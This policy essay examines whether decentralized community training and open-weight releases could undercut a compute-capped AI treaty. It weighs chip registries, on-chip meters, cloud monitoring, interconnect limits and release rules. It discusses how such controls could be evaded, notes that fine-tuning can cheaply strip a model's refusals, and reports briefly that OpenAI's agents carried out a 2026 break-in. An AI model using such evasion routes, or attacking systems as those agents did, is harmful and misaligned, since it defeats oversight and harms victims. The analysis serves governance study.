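Epoch AI estimated INTELLECT-1's score from test results its developers reported. The model scores 28 points below the original GPT-4 and 68 below GPT-6 Astra. But Epoch AI also notes that INTELLECT-1 is about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Alibaba model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computing. So the low score mostly reflects the small size of the training run, and training over internet connections may have done little harm.

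DeepSeek and Moonshot scored 14 points higher than the formula predicts. They had large research teams and could copy what had already worked at American companies. The conversion to ECI is crude and the computing figures are estimates, but a gap this large between community projects and companies is unlikely to be an artefact of either.

### Why Covenant-72B gained so little

Decentralization itself was probably not the main reason. K2, released in 2024, got similar scores with slightly more computing in a central cluster. In small experiments, Lidin and colleagues also found that their training method did better than ordinary training on some of the same tests when both used the same data.

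Data is a more convincing explanation. Ho thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. AI companies filter web pages heavily, generate synthetic text for the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data. Almost 99 per cent of Covenant-72B's training text came from a public collection of web pages.

The architecture could contribute less than a high value of g would imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed most of the gain from a series of language model innovations to two of them: the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Llama 2 already had both, so a model built three years later could not gain from them again.

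Covenant AI also did not use some newer methods. Covenant-72B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters on every token. DeepSeek and Moonshot use mixture-of-experts designs, which get more capability from the same computing. Covenant AI also pre-trained the model on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, half the length Llama 2 could handle.

A community has to settle such choices before volunteers join. A company can run dozens of trial models, and if it finds a flaw in the main run it can start again. Community organisers who discover a better design halfway through have to carry on with the old one or ask contributors to discard weeks of work they have paid for. Covenant AI could still adjust the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, but not the size of the model or how it divides text into tokens.

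Post-training explains part of the gap with today's models, but not the similarity to Llama 2, because the scores in that comparison came from the models before fine-tuning. Covenant AI fine-tuned its chat version only on examples without step-by-step reasoning and did no reinforcement learning. The chat version follows instructions well, scoring 64.7 on one test against 45.5 for K2's chat version, but it scored 55.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, against 69.8 for K2.

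A community could fix many of these problems, because companies that release open weights often publish their methods too. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a rough upper limit on how good a community's model could be. After a sixfold loss from decentralization, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data centre, slightly less than DeepSeek used. A community that matched DeepSeek's data and skill could produce a model about as good, with an ECI score near 146. One that did no better than Covenant AI would end up slightly below the GPT-4 of 2023. The most likely result is somewhere between the two.

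### The models already published

A community can start from the open-weight models that companies have already released. No treaty can recall these models, so the public will keep access to at least their level of capability.

That floor is high. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. The two figures don't match perfectly, since Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and 8 points would take almost seven months at that pace. By 1 September the gap had narrowed to 5 points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Open models were therefore scoring in the high 150s, far above anything a community could expect to train from scratch.

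Mozilla also compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, using data from the research group METR, and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the overall lag at two to five months, according to *Open source*, a page on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

Governments pay particular attention to hacking skills, where the lag is longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In July it reported that the model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months in its earlier tests. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

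Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Despite that lag, Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

In the autumn, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral released those of Mistral Large 4. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. These two models and GLM-5.3 are probably among the best open-weight models at the end of 2026, but one financial benchmark is weak evidence that open models have caught up with closed ones. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new closed models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released that month, and these may have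 widened the gap again.

Companies with data centres trained all the leading open models. Some of these companies have small budgets by industry standards. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But the companies behind the leading open models still have far more resources than any community. Moonshot used 12 times as much computing for Kimi K2.5 as Covenant AI's network supplied for Covenant-72B.

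A release limit would therefore stop the supply of new models, though old ones would stay available, and it would not need to cover many developers.

### What a community could add

Post-training is much cheaper than making a new model. Kimi K2.5 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, so fine-tuning it on a given number of tokens takes less than half the computing that Covenant-72B would need. With 10²² FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft would allow without oversight, a community could fine-tune it on

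10²² ÷ (6 × 32 × 10⁹) ≈ 52 billion tokens

This is more than three times what Covenant AI used to make its chat model.

Memory would be harder to find than computing. At 12 bytes per parameter, updating every weight of this model would take 12 terabytes, the full memory of 150 H100s. Communities can avoid needing most of that memory by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small add-on, as hobbyists do with image models.

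Post-training has produced large gains. Ho's review cites a 2023 study in which individual techniques usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Another study found that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more computing. With g = 3 in the conversion above, a tenfold gain equals about 10 ECI points, which is more than the average gap between open and closed models.

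But Moonshot and Z.ai already use these techniques, so a community can't get the same gains from them. It would have to invent something new or copy an advance that a company had published. INTELLECT-2, in which hundreds of volunteers' machines improved an Alibaba model by a point or two, is probably a better guide to how much a community could improve a model that its developer has already trained heavily.

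Communities can do more in areas that companies neglect. They could adapt a model to a small language or a specialised profession, teach it to use new software, or connect it to a search engine to keep its knowledge up to date. They can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which usually takes very little computing. A government worried about misuse may care more about this than about a small improvement in benchmark scores.

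### The memory needed to run a large model

A published model is of use only to people who can run it. The weights alone take up

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and users can compress it to 4. With 80 gigabytes on an H100 and 24 on a good gaming card, the minimum numbers are:

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H100s at 16 bits | H100s at 4 bits | Gaming cards at 4 bits |
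|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 72 billion | 144 GB | 36 GB | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 25 | 7 | 21 |
| 2.4 trillion | 4,800 GB | 1,200 GB | 60 | 15 | 50 |

A model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, so real systems need somewhat more. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would allow outside a declared facility are enough for a compressed model with 1 trillion parameters, and barely enough for one with 2.4 trillion.

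However, the draft counts computing power, not memory. A mixture-of-experts model can run, though slowly, from a server's ordinary memory, because the processor reads only the parameters in use for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, a server running Kimi K2.5 reads about 16 gigabytes per token. If it reads 500 gigabytes a second, it could produce at most about 30 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. With the 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, which uses 95 billion parameters at a time, the same server could produce about 10 tokens a second. That is enough for one person's questions but slow for an agent working on a long task, since writing a million tokens would take about 28 hours.

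Most individuals will use smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A release limit would end this progress too, because companies also make the best small models, often by training them on the output of their larger ones.

A community that trained its own model would have to consider who could run it. Covenant-72B needs two H100s to run at 16-bit precision. A smaller model trained on more text would have been easier for volunteers to run at home, though probably a little less capable for the same training compute.

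### If the legal frontier also stopped

How far open models would fall behind depends on whether the rules also hold back closed ones. If governments limited releases but did not cap compute, companies would keep improving their private models while the published ones stayed as they were. If the frontier continued to gain 14 ECI points a year, a gap of 5 points would grow to 19 after one year and 33 after two. For comparison, about 32 points separate GPT-4 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three years later.

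In the past, competitors have closed such gaps. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead, and other labs work out what it did, replicate it and catch up. One method they use is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. A release limit would interrupt this cycle because a lab that caught up could no longer publish its model. Communities could still learn from what companies said about their methods, but companies that can't publish models might also publish fewer papers.

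A treaty with a compute cap as low as MIRI's would stop the gap between closed and open models from growing. Closed developers could not legally train larger models either, and could improve their existing ones only by post-training within the limit. They would keep the lead they had when the treaty began, plus whatever that post-training added. Open models would be a few months behind a frontier that had almost stopped moving, a better relative position than under a release limit alone.

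An illegal community run could then exceed what the law allowed companies to train, but for some years it would not beat the models already published. With g = 3, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 would score 136. If the best published model scores 158, the community would have to wait for better methods to overtake it. By the conversion above, a run of fixed size gains about 4.6 points a year, so this would take almost five years. It would take under two years with g = 10, and more than 14 years with the g of 1.5 that Covenant-72B implies.

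### What progress would do to a fixed cap

The same progress would gradually weaken a compute cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that training a model of a given capability takes less hardware each year because methods and chips improve. Inspectors would have to monitor more and more computing over time, or monitor a great deal of it from the start.

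Progress makes up a factor of F in log F / log g years. The table applies this formula to two figures in the MIRI draft: the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4, and the threshold of 10²² FLOP, below which there is no oversight.

| Yearly progress (g) | Years until a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches Grok 4 | Years until a 10²² FLOP run matches a 10²⁴ FLOP run of today |
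|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

To keep capability constant with g = 3, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²² FLOP.

Progress might slow under a cap, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that many improvements help only in larger training runs, and that the computing used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. In its experiments, a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who could not train larger models would lose this kind of gain. According to Epoch AI, the paper estimates that progress at 10²³ FLOP is 2.23-fold a year. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure relies on extrapolating across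 five orders of magnitude.

Ho observes that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data can drive progress on its own. Measurements at fixed training budgets are inconclusive. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's own capability scale, depending on the budget. The MIRI draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would lower g if researchers complied. Existing AI systems could raise g by doing some of the research.

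Distillation would make small runs stronger under any of these assumptions. DistilBERT, a 2019 language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and took only 3 per cent as much computing to train. A community could use Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 as the teacher, since their weights are public, and train a capable small model well below the cap. But a student rarely surpasses its teacher by distillation alone. Ho notes that the technique reduces the computing needed to reach a capability that some larger model already has, but doesn't give access to higher ones. Runs too small for inspectors to notice could therefore approach the level of the published models, but communities would need some other source of progress to go beyond it.

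## What treaty designers can do, and what it costs

Treaty designers can make it harder to train and release a model illegally, or they can give people less reason to try. Most published proposals take the first approach, mainly by controlling chips.

### Controls that survive decentralized training

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls and other limits on computing to stay useful even if developers no longer need one large data centre, because training across distant chips doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. Large companies should also keep most of their lead, since they can copy any method that works well for a community.

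Other controls would weaken. Governments could no longer count on noticing a large training run or stopping it by shutting down one building. Kryś and colleagues also warn that identity checks for cloud customers and tools for monitoring chips are not improving fast enough to catch a run split between providers. They suggest that export controls pay more attention to memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers. Fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, so controlling it could be effective, but scientists doing unrelated work need it too.

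*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, holds that developers who want to avoid regulation could use scattered hardware, so governments must design rules to detect it. It also says that intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized AI stays far behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve.

### Registering and tracking chips

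The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would register clusters rather than individual chips. Governments would have to update the register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting earlier in the supply chain, with a unique identity for every advanced chip and a registry in which makers, sellers and resellers record each transfer.

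Tracking chips is probably more reliable than searching for secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two reasons: few companies make the chips, and distributed training could let many small sites act as one large one. A chip registry would make it hard for a developer to move a cluster abroad unnoticed. It would also reveal most of the hardware used to train Covenant-72B, since every participant used a machine above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

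The registry would have little effect on someone who publishes weights anonymously, but it could affect people who want to run them. The draft also limits each cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory on AI chips, which is too little to hold Kimi K3's full weights. It does not limit a server's ordinary memory.

The register would not include gaming cards, very small clusters or chips whose owners hid them. To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to look for existing chips instead of relying on voluntary declarations. The rules would burden many organisations with no interest in superintelligence. A university with three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to put them in a declared facility, open to foreign inspectors. If the US government seized chips to centralise them, it would probably have to compensate the owners.

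### Hardware that reports on itself

Inspectors would also like to know what registered chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes 20 ways to monitor chips, verify claims about their use or enforce limits on it, and rates how close each is to working. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model, are the least developed. Five of the 20 are ways to monitor computing:

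| Monitoring mechanism | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now if providers cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Near-term | Providers would have to coordinate |
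| Monitoring electricity use | Usable now for rough detection | Other scientific computing looks similar |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research | No working prototype |

Electricity monitoring suits large data centres much better than community runs. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to a figure Ansari cites. A single server like those in the Covenant-72B community run uses at most about 340 kilowatt-hours a day, less than a tenth as much.

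A meter on the chip could in principle work wherever the chip went, which would help against both relocation and community training. One design that Ansari describes puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block counts down an allowance of computing and needs a new licence when it runs out. A block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them together would take up at most

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

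of the transistors on an H100. The difficulty is making the meters secure enough that an owner can't tamper with them. Ansari considers it sufficient for inspectors to be able to tell when someone has tampered, as nuclear inspectors do with seals and cameras.

Even with that lower standard, such meters are years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in April 2026, when the taxonomy appeared, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034, though chips that people already own would not have them.

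Licensing would also give owners less control over their chips. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* objects that chip designers or the US government could decide how buyers use hardware they have paid for. A company in Brazil or India might reasonably worry that Washington would withdraw its licence in an unrelated dispute.

### Duties on cloud providers

A US executive order of October 2023 set reporting rules for very large clusters and required cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is workable, though nobody found out how accurate the reports would be if customers tried to mislead their providers.

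Providers could do part of this without reading a customer's data or code. Under one proposal that Ansari discusses, they would add up the chip-hours each customer used and issue a warning when the total neared a legal threshold. At the speed of Covenant-72B's machines, reaching the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP would take about 12,000 H100-hours. A customer who rented one server with eight H100s for nine weeks would reach it, even if they were only running a finished model.

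Software could then look for signs of training. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, according to Ansari. But if few customers break the rules, most alarms will be false. Suppose 1,000 customers pass the chip-hour mark and ten are training without permission. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time would flag nine or ten of these, along with about 50 innocent customers. Inspectors could check 60 customers, but the innocent ones might have to show them confidential work.

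These duties would affect communities that rent machines and developers who move abroad but keep renting from providers in party states. They would not affect people who own their hardware or rent it in a non-party state. For an anonymous release, duties on sites that host the files and companies that run the model for customers would matter more.

### Limits on data-centre networks

Data centres could also restrict the connections between their servers to prove that they weren't training large models. Servers that answer users' questions hardly need to contact one another, unlike servers training a model together.

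Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested limiting the data rate between two servers with two A100 chips each. In their basic comparison, training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, 100,000 times as much as answering questions did. They found that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would make ordinary training impractically slow. DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the remaining bursts were still easy to see.

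This method would be cheap, because engineers could install simple software in a few weeks, and it would protect privacy, because inspectors would see only how much data moved, not what it contained. However, the data centre's owner controls the prototype's software and could make it report false figures, so a treaty would need something more secure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested only four chips and did not study reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating answers and may need much less communication. A limit on communication between servers also wouldn't prevent small training runs inside one server.

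Inspectors would probably have to lower the bandwidth limit as training methods improved. Covenant-72B's nodes already compressed their updates far more than DiLoCo does. But image generation used up to 700 kilobytes per second in the test, so a much lower limit would interfere with a lawful service.

This measure would mainly affect distributed training by companies and governments, including any that secretly help a community. It would not affect home computers, or data centres in states outside the treaty.

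### Whistleblowers

People inside a project may notice violations that no instrument can detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective and notes their strong precedents. Unlike most other measures, these two could help against all three responses. An employee could report a planned move abroad or a leak of weights, and a volunteer could report an illegal training run.

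Scher and colleagues would offer informants protection, incentives and secure ways to report. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, so many of them could be interviewed. These measures could work well for a company with hundreds of employees, but less well for a small group of friends, or for people in a non-party state where the project is legal and there is nothing to report.

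Some researchers would have to explain their work to inspectors even if they had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse powers to track researchers. They propose international oversight and narrow legal powers as safeguards, but an authoritarian government might ignore these at home.

### Terms for non-parties

How a treaty treats countries that don't join matters more to a developer who wants to relocate than any inspection technology. The MIRI draft would deny those countries AI chips and offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that export controls also reduce the number of governments that need to cooperate, because fewer countries have chips.

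Ansari points out that export controls assume governments can detect when chips are resold through third countries, but provide no way to do this. The controls also would not remove the chips that non-parties already own, which could support several years of training.

The draft would also burden non-parties that have no AI industry. Its definition of advanced chips covers everything made with a 28-nanometre process or better, a manufacturing generation from about 2011. Parties would need authorisation to sell these chips to non-parties, so a country that stayed out might have trouble importing ordinary computers, phones or cars.

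A country might accept inspections without joining a treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it allows inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues would like a similar arrangement for AI, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Designers could offer the same terms to a country like Switzerland, which might dislike a treaty led by the United States and China but be willing to open its one large supercomputer to inspectors in return for new chips.

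Some countries would probably still refuse to join. The NPT has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after withdrawing. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the treaty as dangerous as a nuclear war, so they would accept harsher measures against holdouts than most governments would for a lesser risk.

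### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks this approach misunderstands what AI is. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes AI as a collection of uses for ordinary computing, built from devices, networks, data and software that people also use for everything else. In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller compares five proposals for governing AI with these four elements and finds that the proposals would require control of all four. Governing AI in this sense, he writes, "means total control of distributed computing". He expects such control to harm free expression and competition, and would prefer rules for particular applications.

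The MIRI draft fits his description surprisingly well. It would register chips, define a cluster by its network speed, give inspectors access to training data and allow only approved software techniques in monitored runs.

But the draft applies these controls only above certain sizes. It leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP alone, and a good gaming card would take years to do that much computing. A treaty of this kind only has to make large illegal runs too slow to be worthwhile, and Scher and colleagues expect the limit on undeclared clusters to do that. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains that this might be feasible because very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so governments can detect chips, count them and deny people access to them. The article also calls control over computing "a double-edged sword" that governments could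 use against civil liberties.

Mueller's alternative also has a gap, because rules for banks or hospitals that use AI would do little to stop someone from downloading a model and using it for an attack.

His objection becomes more serious the longer a treaty lasts. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a single gaming card after four or five. Scher and colleagues accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous at this rate, but they doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

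Their solution is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. This would spare owners of home computers, but scientists would lose the freedom to study and publish some kinds of mathematics and software. A treaty that lasted a few years could probably avoid the total control that Mueller fears, but one that lasted decades would have to either suppress research successfully or monitor a much larger share of ordinary computing.

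### The case for open weights

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) sets out AI companies' detailed case for open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed the first version on 24 July 2026, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). The version Microsoft published in August lists more than 250 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Nous Research and Prime Intellect, but not Anthropic. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so their interest is commercial as well as principled.

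Their first concern is concentration of power. They argue that if a few companies own all the advanced models, competition will fall and society will depend on a few points of failure. More than 200 American start-ups made a similar argument against a ban on foreign open models, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The argument is strongest against a release limit without a compute cap, which would let private models pull further ahead of open ones. Scher and colleagues also worry about concentration, but they think the greater danger is superintelligence itself, which might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology.

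The signatories also say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find faults more easily in open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that when Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate the break-in of July 2026, the attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own agents. An open model therefore helped repair damage caused by a closed company's system. But the skills that help defenders find security flaws also help attackers, and nobody can supply open weights only to defenders.

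National independence may be the hardest of these concerns for the MIRI draft to address. Larger training runs need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either could stop Switzerland from training another Apertus. The letter's signatories are mainly concerned about American independence, but their argument that organisations should control the technology they rely on applies just as well to other countries.

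Privacy matters both when people use a model and when they train one. The signatories point out that an organisation with open weights can keep its data on its own machines. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralized methods could let hospitals or companies train a model together without sending their records to a central developer. The MIRI draft would require inspectors to examine training data under supervision and bar them from copying it, but some owners would still refuse to take part.

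The letter concedes that once weights are public, modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Its signatories want protections against "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Scher and colleagues want to prevent a harm that might leave nobody able to respond. Their disagreement depends on whether society could recover from the first serious disaster. Waiting for evidence is sensible if it could, but otherwise the evidence would come too late.

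### A lawful way to release models

The letter also warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", which amounts to predicting relocation. A treaty could reduce that risk by making lawful release quick and dependable.

The MIRI draft gives small projects a good deal of certainty, because they need no approval below 10²² FLOP. Larger projects would have much less. The article on training sets no deadline for deciding whether to approve them. It lists insufficient access to the training data as a ground for refusal but doesn't rule out others. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also lower the compute limits immediately for up to 30 days, which might make a community's lawful project illegal halfway through.

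Designers could fix this without raising the cap. The draft already lets the technical body presume approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology. Designers could extend this to open models trained with familiar methods. Inspectors can request a copy of the finished model, so independent evaluators could test it before publication. A deadline and written reasons for refusal would protect applicants from delay. Evaluators and taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

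The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, has proposed something similar for American companies. AI labs want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. In return, the Institute would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. It argues that American releases are irregular and voluntary, so developers can't plan around them. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones.

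The Institute aims to compete with China, so its plan would need changes to fit a treaty that both countries led. The Institute also admits that few models may be strong enough to attract users, safe enough to publish and harmless to the labs' business. But the schedule would work even under a strict compute cap, because companies could release closed models they had trained before the treaty. People would then have lawful access to models far better than a community could train.

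This would probably reduce the motive to evade for most people. Interest in the leaked LLaMA models faded once Meta published a better one, and Prime Intellect and Nous Research built on companies' open weights when good ones were available. Few volunteers would risk prosecution to make a model worse than one they could download legally. With fewer people involved, illegal projects would have fewer chips, and inspectors could concentrate on the projects that remained.

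Treaty designers would still need chip controls, because lawful releases would not satisfy everyone. Some people object to any government approval, and some token projects need an ambitious training run to attract investors. Evaluators would reject the models most useful for attacks, which some people would most want to leak. A company whose business depends on publishing the newest model might still move abroad if the release schedule left it too far behind its competitors.

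Each approval would also be permanent. Users can cheaply train a published model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so evaluators would have to test what it can do without its refusals before release.
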